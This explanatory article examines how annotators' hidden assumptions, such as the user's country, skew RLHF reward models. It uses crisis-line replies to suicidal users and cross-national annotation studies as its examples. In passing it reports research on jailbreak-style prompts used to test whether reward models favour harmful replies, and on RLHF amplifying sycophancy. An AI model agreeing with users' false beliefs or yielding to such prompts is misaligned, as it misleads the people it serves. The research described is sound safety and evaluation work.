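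The right response depends on the user's circumstances as well as their country. In 2021, Canada extended eligibility for assisted death to people with incurable conditions who are not close to death, and it planned to include people whose only condition is a mental illness from March 2027. In October 2026, its justice minister announced that the government would suspend that plan indefinitely. A Canadian whose only condition is depression therefore can't obtain an assisted death, and a chatbot that treated their question as a routine request about eligibility might miss a person in crisis.

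Laws on speech differ just as sharply. If a user asks whether they may hang a Nazi flag from their balcony, the answer in Germany is generally no, because section 86a of the Criminal Code bans the public display of Nazi symbols outside exceptions such as education and art. In the United States, the First Amendment generally prevents the government from punishing the display. An annotator in either country who correctly applies their own country's law could therefore rank first a reply that is wrong for a user in the other.

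### Whether a reply should follow local law

One reason to follow local law is that the user has to live under it. If a California company's chatbot misjudges the law in Lagos, the user there risks arrest and the company doesn't. Legislatures and courts also have an authority over their own citizens that a foreign company lacks, including on moral questions.

The Media Line's *Pakistan’s Federal Shariat Court Rules Decriminalization of Attempted Suicide Contrary to Islamic Law* reports that the court defended punishing attempted suicide because the state has a duty to protect life and fear of legal action deters attempts. The court added that mental illness is not the only cause, citing hunger strikes and attempts linked to terrorism, and that the constitution already provides relief for people with mental impairments. Nigeria's Senate President, Godswill Akpabio, has also argued that removing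 the penalties could encourage attempts, as allAfrica's *Akpabio Insists On Jail Term As Senate Considers Suicide Bill* reports.

The evidence does not support the claim that punishing suicide attempts deters suicide. IASP cites a comparison of 20 countries that punish attempts with 20 similar countries that do not, which found no substantial evidence that suicide rates were consistently lower in the countries that punish them. A study of 171 countries found higher rates where the law penalises suicide. This does not show that the laws cause suicides, because the countries differ in many other ways and punishment makes the figures less reliable.

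Critics of these laws also object on principle. Pakistan's government told the court that a person who attempts suicide is a victim who needs treatment. The WHO holds that criminalisation denies people basic rights, including access to health services. On this view, a chatbot that reproached a suicidal user for planning a crime would add to the fear that keeps people from seeking help. Laws restricting speech raise a similar objection, because a chatbot that obeyed every local law would have to refuse political criticism wherever a government had banned it.

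Developers can resolve some of this disagreement by distinguishing between telling users about a law and endorsing it. A chatbot can treat a Pakistani user as warmly as anyone else, avoid any suggestion of wrongdoing, and still consider the risk of arrest when it suggests whom to call. Critics of criminalisation and many people who support the law could both accept that reply.

Deciding whether to mention the law to someone in crisis is harder. A warning might frighten them out of calling an ambulance, but without one they might be unprepared for the police. The answer probably depends on how the local police behave and how urgent the danger is, which can't be learned from the statutes.

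## The theory: one reward model, annotators with different assumed users

A developer can look up which crisis lines operate in a user's country, but a reward model learns from comparisons that don't record which country each annotator assumed. The assumed country is hidden context, as are the annotator's identity and instructions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) derives mathematically what a reward model learns when such context is hidden.

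They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. A reward model trained on their feedback favours those answers, so the chatbot mentions the grant less often. This harms students who need the grant, even though every customer reports their preference accurately.

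### An invented example

The following example uses invented numbers. A user writes that they want to end their life and does not mention a country. Reply N gives a US crisis number. Reply G asks where the user is and offers an international directory of crisis lines. Seventy percent of the annotators assume the user is in the United States, and they prefer N in 80% of comparisons. The other 30% assume the user is elsewhere, and they prefer N in 10%.

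The reward model receives all these comparisons without the assumed country, so the preference for N that it learns from is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 59% preference for N puts its score ln(0.59 / 0.41) = 0.36 above G's. But if only 10% of the chatbot's users are in the United States, the preference for N, weighted by where users live, is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. The gap is then ln(0.17 / 0.83) = −1.59, so G should have the higher score.

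| Assumed users | Preference for N | Score of N minus score of G |
|---|---|---|
| All in the US | 80% | +1.39 |
| All elsewhere | 10% | −2.20 |
| 70% in the US, as the annotators assume | 59% | +0.36 |
| 10% in the US, as in reality | 17% | −1.59 |

The pooled preference crosses 50% when four in seven annotators, about 57%, assume a US user. The reward model ranks G first at 56% and N first at 58%, so slightly different recruitment or one more line in the instructions could reverse the order. The share of OpenAI's annotators who assume a US user is unknown and could be above or below 57%.

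### Why the reward model ranks replies by Borda count

With two replies, the reward model sides with the pooled majority. Annotators often rank more than two, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning then orders the replies by Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A reply's Borda count is the average rate at which annotators prefer it to the replies sampled for comparison:

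BC(a) = average of P(a preferred to b) over the sampled replies b

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the reward model assigns higher scores to replies that win more often on average. Fitting the model adjusts each reply's score until the average win rate predicted by the Bradley-Terry formula matches the reply's average win rate in the data, and raising a reply's score always raises its predicted win rate.

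Hidden context does no damage if it only adds random noise of the same kind to every reply, as tired annotators might. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores then rank replies by their average value to people. That condition doesn't hold in the crisis-line example, because the user's country changes the value of N far more than the value of G.

A reply's Borda count also depends on which other replies it is compared with. Suppose the model sometimes writes a third reply, a one-sentence apology, and annotators as a whole prefer N to it 80% of the time and G to it 90% of the time. These numbers are invented too. A reply paired with itself counts as a tie.

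| Mix of sampled replies | Borda count of N | Borda count of G |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 63% | 60% |
| 20% N, 20% G, 60% apology | 70% | 72% |

N leads in the first row and G in the second, though the annotators' preferences are the same in both. G does better than N against the apology, so G ranks higher when the model writes more apologies.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) showed that this dependence on sampling remains even with unlimited data. To see how often it matters, they took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how strongly Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each answer. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23 percentage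 points of the mix of answers was enough to change the ranking. These results come from survey data, not chatbot data, so the 20% is not an estimate of the rate in preference datasets.

Near-copies of a reply shift the mix in the same way. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies in crowded clusters, but it requires the developer to define how similar two replies are. This is hard for replies that list crisis lines, because two replies that differ only in the phone number are almost identical as text but may differ in whether they connect the user to help.

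The Borda result applies to an ideal reward model that can give each reply any score. Real reward models calculate all their scores from one shared set of parameters, so improving the fit on some comparisons can worsen it on others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank reply X above reply Y even when every annotator prefers Y. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), other researchers have since found that reweighting the comparisons can prevent this.

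### Why more comparisons do not help

With 1,000 comparisons of N and G, the 59% figure would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, and with 100,000 the margin would be about 0.3. More comparisons bring the estimate closer to 59%, which is the wrong number for a service with 10% of its users in the United States.

Checking annotators against one another doesn't help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when a shared working condition biases many raters, they agree with one another, so quality control based on agreement leaves the bias in place. A shared assumption about the user's country would survive for the same reason.

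Taking a majority vote on each pair, which Halpern and colleagues say many developers do, makes the skew worse. If panels of five annotators voted on N and G, N would win a majority about 67% of the time, up from 59%, and the score gap would nearly double to 0.69.

Comparisons also record which reply an annotator prefers but not how much the difference matters. A US user who receives G loses perhaps a minute, while a user in Kenya who receives N may call a number that does not connect. Suppose 59% of people would gain one unit of benefit from N, and 41% would gain ten from G. G is then better on average by 3.5 units. If the 59% would instead gain ten units from N and the 41% only one from G, N would be better by 5.5. The comparisons would look the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that any fixed method of turning comparisons into scores will get the order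 of average benefit wrong for some population, however many comparisons it receives.

Shirali and colleagues found that knowing which pairs of comparisons came from the same annotator is enough to estimate how much annotators' preferences vary, which cannot be estimated from anonymous data. Developers could keep that information at almost no cost. For crisis lines, it would be even simpler to ask annotators which country they had in mind.

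Siththaranjan and colleagues also built a detector for hidden context, called distributional preference learning. It gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one, and a wide range suggests that something missing from the data affected people's choices. They tested it on Anthropic's dataset, in which annotators ranked some replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The model was not given the criterion used for each ranking. In one version of the method, the prompt and reply explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two.

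The mixture also affected safety. The researchers used prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful replies and checked how often a reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. Another version of the new method, which marked down replies with uncertain scores, reduced this to 13.4%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. A developer could use the same approach to find crisis replies that divide annotators. It would not show why they disagree, though, and the reason might be a reply's tone rather than the country it suits.

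### How training turns a slim majority into a near-certainty

A 59% preference does not lead to a chatbot that gives N 59% of the time. As the first section showed, RLHF at its optimum multiplies the starting model's odds by exp(score gap / β), where β weights the penalty for drifting from that model. If the starting model writes N and G equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of N over G become

(0.59 / 0.41)^(1/0.1) = 1.44^10 ≈ 38

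At odds of 38 to 1, the chatbot gives N in about 97% of its replies. With the user-weighted preference of 17%, it would give N about once in eight million replies, so the choice of whose assumptions to count determines what almost every user sees.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derived the same kind of amplification in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They noted that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the example uses the value in that range that amplifies least. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) reports experiments with two small language models in which minority preferences almost disappeared. In practice, training stops before the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

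The starting model also matters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies chatbots' tendency to agree with users' false beliefs, but its analysis applies to any unwanted feature of a reply. Training amplifies the feature if it is more common among high-scoring replies, but the effect almost vanishes when the starting model's replies rarely vary in that feature. In the invented example, a starting model that wrote N in 10% of cases would write it in 81% after training, while one that wrote it in 0.1% of cases would reach only about 4%. The starting rate may not be low, since the OpenAI baseline in the second section produced a US number without any self-harm rankings.

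Some developers skip this kind of training and have the model write several candidates, then send the highest-scoring one. Shapira and colleagues show that this also amplifies the feature. If the model initially produces N half the time, choosing from four candidates would give the user N about 94% of the time, even if N scores only slightly higher.

Amplification can be useful. Slocum and colleagues point out that favouring the majority removes noise when annotators disagree because of random mistakes. If a user is known to be in Ohio, the chatbot should give a working US number every time, rather than in only 80% of conversations.

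Slocum and colleagues also propose a training method that can make a chatbot's replies match the proportions in the preference data. This suits questions of opinion, where a chatbot might present minority views as often as people hold them, but it would not suit questions about crisis lines. The chatbot would give N to 59% of users, chosen at random. Since 90% of users live outside the United States, more than half of its replies would send someone abroad to an American number.

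### Recording the country and reweighting the annotators

The most direct remedy is to record the hidden context, here the assumed user's country, and give it to the reward model as an input. The model can then learn both gaps at the top of the first table, +1.39 for users in the United States and −2.20 for users elsewhere, so each group gets the reply that annotators preferred for it. A later section covers tests of reward models that receive such context.

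*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests a related design, in which the reward model receives the annotator's characteristics and predicts how people with different characteristics would rate a reply. It then combines those predictions across a sample that represents everyone the system affects. For crisis lines, the developer would have to choose the characteristic carefully. Annotators in Manila who picture an American user would count as Filipino, so their preference for a US number would look like a Filipino preference. Stating the user's country in the prompt before anyone ranks the replies avoids this problem.

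Reweighting keeps a single score for each reply but changes how much each comparison counts. Survey researchers do this when their sample doesn't match the population, and *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) adapts the technique to training data without collecting new annotations. In the invented example, each comparison by an annotator who assumed a US user would count one-seventh as much as before, and each remaining comparison would count three times as much. The pooled preference for N would fall from 59% to 17%, and the chatbot would give nearly everyone G.

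Reweighting makes the result rest mostly on 30% of the annotators, so 1,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 370 unweighted ones. It also gives US users a reply that annotators with US users in mind preferred only 20% of the time.

Neither remedy lets the chatbot tailor its reply to each user's country if it can't tell where the user is. A reward model may correctly score N above G for Ohio and below G for Nairobi, but a chatbot that sees the same message from both places has to answer both the same way. Training then favours the reply with the higher average score across the countries attached to the training prompts. If 10% of those prompts carry a US label, G leads by 1.84. If 70% do, because the developer copied the annotators' assumptions, N leads by 0.31 and the original error returns. Reweighting can at least make the default reply the one that is better for most users.

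Reply G avoids this problem by asking for the user's country, which becomes part of the conversation once the user answers. Annotators who rank single replies may undervalue the question, because they see the delay it causes but not the better answer that follows.

### When people disagree about what is right

People in the same country, given the same facts, disagree about whether a chatbot should urge a suicidal teenager to tell their parents. Knowing the user's country therefore doesn't settle that question, though it can settle which crisis line to give. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should approach such questions through social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

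They give an example with 23 voters and three options. Suppose the options are replies to that teenager: A urges them to tell their parents tonight, B suggests telling an adult they trust, and C leaves the family out of it.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and counts again, puts A first. Ranked pairs puts B first. The methods disagree because the majority preferences form a cycle: 12 of the 23 voters prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. The winner therefore depends on the method, and a developer who trains one reward model on these voters has chosen a method, perhaps without noticing.

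The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a voting method must always follow a single person, a dictator, if it meets three conditions: it turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking, it respects unanimous preferences, and its ordering of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Borda count avoids dictatorship by violating the third condition, which is why adding apologies to the sample could reverse the order of N and G.

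Combining preferences can still be worthwhile despite Arrow's theorem. Conitzer and colleagues take the theorem to mean that a sensible method must let other options influence how any two options rank to some extent, and developers can still compare methods by their other properties. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours replies that most people find acceptable over those that some people love and others hate, which a developer may well want for a self-harm reply to a stranger. Critics usually complain that it rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Borda count selects the medium length, although long or short summaries would satisfy people more on average.

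Siththaranjan and colleagues argue that Borda count gave too little weight to the low-income students who badly needed to hear about the Pell Grant, but that a system that favored whoever felt most strongly could also be dangerous.

Another proposal, called a maximal lottery, is to choose replies at random, with probabilities set so that no other way of choosing beats it on average in head-to-head votes. For the 23 voters, it would select A about 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. Halpern and colleagues report that, when developers see only anonymous comparisons, this method has close to the smallest possible worst-case loss in average benefit. Its drawback in this setting is that two teenagers in the same situation could receive opposite advice by chance.

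Changing the voting method would not fix the result in the crisis-line example. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows how developers can make a reward model follow methods other than Borda count by changing the formula that penalises its errors. But with two replies and 59% of annotators preferring N, Borda count, instant runoff, ranked pairs and the maximal lottery all choose N. A voting method only combines the votes, and here the votes are based on a mistaken belief about who is asking.

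Whether the annotators should represent the users therefore depends on what the developer wants from the annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement, in which case it doesn't matter whether the pool is representative. They may supply evidence that the designers lack, or they may have some authority of their own, as a legislature does. Crisis numbers fit the evidence role. The question about parents fits the authority role better, and in that role leaving out a group of users is unfair even if including them would not change the result.

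A developer could also train separate systems instead of looking for a single ranking. Conitzer and colleagues consider, for instance, one system for each country, trained on its own citizens' feedback. They warn that this could divide people unnecessarily and that the systems might come into conflict. It also wouldn't resolve disagreement within a country. A teenager whose views differ from those of most people in their country would still receive the reply the majority prefers.

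Personalisation goes further and fits the chatbot to each user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes a method that infers a user's hidden context from several comparisons the user has made. But nobody should have to rank pairs of replies before getting help in a crisis. A single question can establish the user's country, but it may take a longer conversation to find out whether it is safe for this teenager's parents to know.

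## Annotation studies: how safety judgments differ between countries

In the previous section's invented example, annotators who pictured American users had very different preferences from everyone else. Researchers have asked real annotators in different countries to judge the same material and measured how much they disagree. The researchers recorded where annotators lived or were born, not which user they imagined, and most asked whether a text was unsafe or offensive rather than which of two replies was better. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about crisis lines, but they show how much an annotator's country tends to matter.

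### The United States and India

For DICES-990, the larger part of the DICES dataset, Aroyo and colleagues took 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited 93 annotators in India and 80 in the United States. Each annotator judged only part of the set, but every conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, compared with three to five in most projects. Annotators answered 24 questions about the chatbot's last reply, on subjects such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. If an annotator marked the reply unsafe on any question, the researchers recorded their overall verdict as unsafe.

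Some of the conversations are mild. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate people's answers, reproduces one in which the chatbot asks whether the user is going to be okay. The user says yes, and the chatbot then says they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Facts about India or the United States would not settle whether that is unsafe, because the answer depends on whether the annotator finds the chatbot considerate or cold.

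*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) measured how much annotators in the same country disagreed. The researchers coded each annotator's 24 answers about a conversation as 72 zeros and ones, three for each question (safe, unsafe or unsure), and calculated the average distance between pairs of annotators. This distance was 0.030 in the United States and 0.064 in India. When two annotators answer a question differently, two of the 72 entries differ. If the distance is the share of entries that differ, pairs of annotators disagreed on an average of about 1.1 of the 24 questions per conversation in the United States and about 2.3 in India.

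The researchers recruited through two annotation platforms, and the platform seems to matter about as much as the country:

| Average distance between annotators | Platform 1 | Platform 2 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.018 | 0.043 |
| India | 0.045 | 0.082 |

Americans on the second platform disagreed with one another almost as much as Indians on the first. The overall difference between platforms was not statistically significant, but the groups were small. Only 12 Indian annotators came from the second platform, and the men among them had an average distance of 0.123, so a few people may account for much of the gap between the countries.

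These distances show how consistent each group was, not how strict. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) provides evidence on strictness from a reanalysis of DICES-990 and seven other datasets. It groups annotators by the typical values of their country, but DICES-990 has only two countries, so its groups are India and the United States. Adding up the published counts shows that most of the Indian annotators called the reply unsafe in 223 conversations (22.5%), and most of the American annotators did so in 127 (12.8%). In 130 conversations, the ratings made it more likely than not that majorities in the two countries would disagree about whether the reply was safe. The Indian annotators were the stricter group in 107 of these, so a developer who had asked only Americans would have labelled those replies safe.

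The scoring rule may exaggerate this gap. On a 24-question form, an annotator who wrongly marks a harmless reply unsafe on 1% of questions, independently each time, would give 21% of harmless replies an overall verdict of unsafe. At an error rate of 2%, the figure would be 38%. A slight difference in how carefully annotators fill in the form could therefore produce a large gap in verdicts, even if they agree on what is safe.

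Annotators also contradicted themselves. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues collected the ratings in two rounds four months apart, and 19 people took part in both. When rating the same conversations again, eleven of them changed at least ten answers, and one changed 3,199. Some of the disagreement between countries must come from this kind of inconsistency.

### What the multilevel models add

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, carried out a more detailed analysis of 252 annotators and 1,340 conversations, made up of DICES-990 and a second set of 350. They used multilevel models, which separate the strictness of individual annotators from the severity of individual conversations:

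rating = α + aᵢ + cⱼ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + ε

Here α is the overall average, aᵢ is the strictness of annotator i, and cⱼ is the severity of conversation j. Each X records whether the annotator belongs to a group, such as women, and its β is the effect of belonging to that group. ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain. The models are Bayesian, so they give a range of plausible values for each effect and the probability that the effect lies in that range.

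Homan and colleagues included ethnicity, gender, age, education and the round of data collection in their models, but not country. Ethnicity made little clear difference by itself, but it did in combination with gender. South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to give a verdict other than "safe", while East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation "unsafe".

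Most of the 46 South Asian annotators probably lived in India, because the first two rounds drew annotators from India and the United States and the third only from the United States. A difference between South Asian and White annotators could therefore come from country, ethnicity or both. South Asian annotators' verdicts also changed sharply between the first and third rounds, while White annotators' estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose only from 7% to 13%. The third round contained more severe content, and Homan and colleagues suggest that annotators of colour may be more sensitive to it. But the South Asian annotators in that round were also different people, living in a different country and judging different conversations, so the comparison can't separate these possible causes.

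A model that included only the annotator and the conversation explained about 59% of the variation in ratings. Adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and round raised this to about 60%. Demographic groups help explain why some annotators are stricter than others, but they add little once the model accounts for each person's habits.

### Disagreement inside one country

The second set of conversations, DICES-350, shows how much people within one country disagree. All its annotators lived in the United States, and each judged all 350 conversations. After removing careless annotators, Aroyo and colleagues had 104 left, spread across ethnic and age groups.

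In one conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black annotators called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators, and suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference. An annotator abroad might not recognise the reference, and a rating of safe would then reflect missing knowledge rather than different values.

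Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, developed a way to test whether a group shares a distinct point of view. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The researchers calculated alpha among members of a group and a matching figure for agreement between members and everyone else, then divided the first by the second. A ratio above 1 means members agree with one another more than with outsiders. To check whether a ratio could be due to chance, they shuffled the demographic labels among the annotators many times and counted how often the shuffled groups produced a ratio at least as extreme.

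In DICES-350, Latino and Latina annotators had an agreement (alpha) of 0.215 among themselves and 0.189 with others, a ratio of 1.14. White men had the highest ratio, at 1.26, and called nearly three conversations safe for each one they called unsafe. The ratio for Asian women was 0.54, so they agreed with other annotators much more than with one another. Neither age nor gender had a significant effect alone. Only the ratio for White men remained significant after correction for testing many groups, and that group had just nine annotators.

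Professional background also affects safety judgments. A trust and safety expert judged each DICES-350 conversation too, and disagreed with most annotators on 34% of them. In nearly all of these cases, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the annotators called it safe. The American and Indian majorities in DICES-990 probably disagreed on 13% of conversations. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different conversations, but it suggests that training in a safety policy can change a verdict at least as often as moving the work to another country.

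### Offensive posts in eight regions

D3CODE, a dataset from Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues at Google, contains offensiveness ratings from 4,309 annotators in 21 countries across eight regions, with more than 500 annotators in each region. They rated 4,554 English-language social media posts on a five-point scale. At least three people from every region judged each post, so each post has about 24 ratings.

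Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the same measures to D3CODE. Sinosphere is their name for China and countries with close cultural links to it.

| Region | Agreement within the region | Agreement with other regions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 |
| Arab countries | 0.133 | 0.113 | 1.17 |
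| Latin America | 0.129 | 0.112 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.118 | 0.103 | 1.15 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 |

In six of the eight regions, people agreed with one another significantly more than with outsiders, although the results for Arab countries, Latin America and Oceania were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. However, the gaps between the first two columns are small, and the values in both are much closer to 0 than to 1. Two North Americans often disagreed about whether a post was offensive, and a North American and someone from another continent were only slightly more likely to disagree.

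People within regions also differed by age. Western Europeans aged 18 to 30 had an alpha of 0.177, the highest of any significant group, while people aged 30 to 50 in the Sinosphere had an alpha of only 0.033. Scores for whole regions average over these differences.

D3CODE is strong evidence that what people find offensive differs by region, because annotators in every region judged the same posts. But those posts were written by strangers online, and someone who tolerates an insult in a comment section may still expect a chatbot to be gentle with a suicidal user.

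### Preferences in live conversations

Participants in DICES and D3CODE rated material that the researchers had chosen. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues let participants choose their own topics for PRISM, released in 2024. About 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, held roughly 8,000 conversations with 21 language models. At the start of each conversation, they scored replies from up to four models, without guidelines on what made a reply good.

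Location affected what participants asked about. In almost every region, they brought up abortion less often than those in the United States. Location also affected how the models ranked. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral 7B placed seven positions higher among participants in Africa, and Llama 7B placed seven positions lower among participants in Asia.

A developer who relied on one region's scores might therefore have picked a different model. But people in different places asked different questions, so the rankings don't show that they wanted different answers to the same question. A model that handles abortion badly would lose more points in the United States, where the topic came up more often, even if everyone had identical tastes. The regional samples were also uneven, and only those for the United States and Britain were designed to be representative.

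Because PRISM lacks guidelines, it is useful for studying personal preferences, including what people find caring, but less useful for checking facts such as phone numbers.

Preference data can miss differences between countries even when the annotators come from many places. In 2025, Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues surveyed about 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied considerably more than the replies of 21 leading language models. When the researchers built preference data in the usual way, by sampling several replies from a model, the replies were too alike to show how people's values differed.

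The same problem could affect crisis lines. If a model writes four replies to a suicidal user and all of them give a US number, an annotator in Nairobi can rank them by tone but cannot express a preference for a Kenyan service. The resulting data would look the same as an Ohio annotator's, and hiring more Kenyan annotators would not help.

To fix this, the researchers instructed the model to write replies that reflected different values. Training methods then learned people's varied preferences much better. The researchers used this approach to build Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by annotators in five countries. For crisis lines, a developer would need to vary the services in the replies as well as the values.

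### How much of the disagreement country explains

Saakyan and colleagues compared the effect of culture across datasets. Their literature search found 1,062 candidate records, but only eight datasets reported both where annotators came from and personal details such as age and gender. For each dataset, they fitted a multilevel model and then added the annotator's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values and history according to the World Values Survey. They measured how much this reduced the unexplained variation in strictness between annotators.

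| Material that annotators judged | Reduction in variation between annotators |
|---|---|
| Generated images, for stereotypes | 18.4% |
| Hostile chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | 7.6% |
| Social media posts, for offensiveness (D3CODE) | 5.2% |
| Harmful topics, for severity | 3.3% |
| Generated images, for safety | 2.6% |
| Possible hate speech | 1.7% (not significant) |
| Live chatbot conversations (PRISM) | 1.4% |
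| Posts, for toxicity | 0.4% (not significant) |

The average is 5.1%, but it falls to 3.2% without the dataset in the first row. In that dataset, people from each culture judged their own set of images, so differences between the images may have contributed to the effect. Ethnicity, age and gender together reduced the variation by about as much as cultural zone did, 5.3% on average. In six of the eight datasets, cultural zone still improved the predictions after the researchers accounted for these three traits.

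Even these percentages may overstate the importance of country, because they are shares of the variation between annotators, not of all the variation in the ratings. In the toxicity dataset, the model's estimated variance was 4.29 between posts and 0.53 between annotators. A model of this type fixes the remaining variance at about 3.29. Differences in strictness between annotators therefore made up only 6.5% of the total variance, and a factor that explained 5% of those differences would account for about 0.3% of the total.

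However, comparing countries by average strictness can miss the differences that matter for crisis lines. Suppose half the replies give a British number and half give an American one, and annotators approve only of replies with their own country's number. British and American annotators would disagree about every reply, but adding country to the model would explain nothing because both groups approve of half the replies and are therefore equally strict.

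To find disagreements about particular items, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups according to two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression. For every item and group, they estimated H, the probability that most people in the group would call the item unsafe. They then calculated a score for each group:

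S = H(this group) × [1 − H(second group)] × [1 − H(third group)] × …

S is the probability that a given group alone would call an item unsafe, assuming the groups' verdicts are independent. The researchers called an item culturally sensitive if S was above 0.5 for any group. A D3CODE post that attacked the Roman Catholic Church easily qualified. All five annotators from countries with traditional and self-expression values found it offensive, compared with none of the eight from countries with secular and self-expression values.

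By this definition, 485 (10.9%) of the 4,453 D3CODE posts with enough ratings were culturally sensitive. Of these, 289 drew objections only from the group with traditional values and an emphasis on security. In DICES-990, 13.1% of conversations were culturally sensitive (the 130 mentioned earlier). Raising the cut-off for S from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced these shares to 3.4% in D3CODE and 7.5% in DICES-990.

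Chance accounts for some of these items, because the method accepts groups with as few as three annotators. If two groups of three had identical views, and each annotator was equally likely to call a post safe or unsafe, the method would still label the post culturally sensitive 22% of the time. Most posts are less evenly split, and larger groups make such errors less likely, so chance doesn't explain the whole 10%. But the true share of posts that divide cultures is probably lower, and the result at the stricter cut-off is more reliable.

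Saakyan and colleagues asked four fairly small language models to play annotators from different cultures, which could save developers money if it worked. On D3CODE, none of the models consistently did better than a rule that labelled every post unsafe. The researchers also trained two models to pick out culturally sensitive posts so that people could check those first. The better one scored 0.72 on a measure where labelling every post sensitive would score 0.67. Such a model might help a developer decide which items to send to annotators abroad, but it wouldn't replace those annotators.

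### Clinicians' ratings of mental health replies

In October 2025, OpenAI published a review of how ChatGPT responded to users in mental distress. More than 170 clinicians contributed, and psychiatrists and psychologists rated over 1,800 replies, about a third of which concerned suicide or self-harm. Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

Even specialists disagreed on roughly a quarter of their judgments. OpenAI recruited them from a network whose members had practised in 60 countries, but it did not publish their ratings by country. The disagreement could come from national differences in clinical practice, different schools of therapy, or borderline replies. Even when the clinicians agreed, they may have shared a wrong assumption about the patient's country.

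These percentages are not comparable with the alphas above, because they include agreement by chance. If clinicians judged half the replies acceptable, two who decided at random would agree 50% of the time, and an observed rate of 74% would be 48% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If they judged 80% of the replies acceptable, chance agreement would be 68%, and the same observed rate would be only 19% of the way.

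### What nationality stands in for

An annotator's country can be a proxy for their values, religion, language, ethnicity, schooling, or experience of the local police and hospitals. What a developer should do depends on which of these explains the difference in safety judgments. If the cause is ethnicity, a developer could recruit a more diverse group of annotators in its own country. If it is knowledge of local services, the developer needs people who know the place, or a good directory.

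The studies can separate these causes only in part. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a dataset of ratings of generated images, used annotators who all lived in Britain or the United States but had been born in 50 countries. Saakyan and colleagues found that cultural zone predicted these ratings when it was based on country of birth but not when it was based on nationality. The effect of birthplace disappeared once they accounted for ethnicity, age and gender. In PRISM, too, country of birth predicted safety scores slightly better than country of residence. Someone who grew up in Lagos and lives in London may judge tone by Lagos standards but know London phone numbers, so a single entry for "country" can be right for one purpose and wrong for the other.

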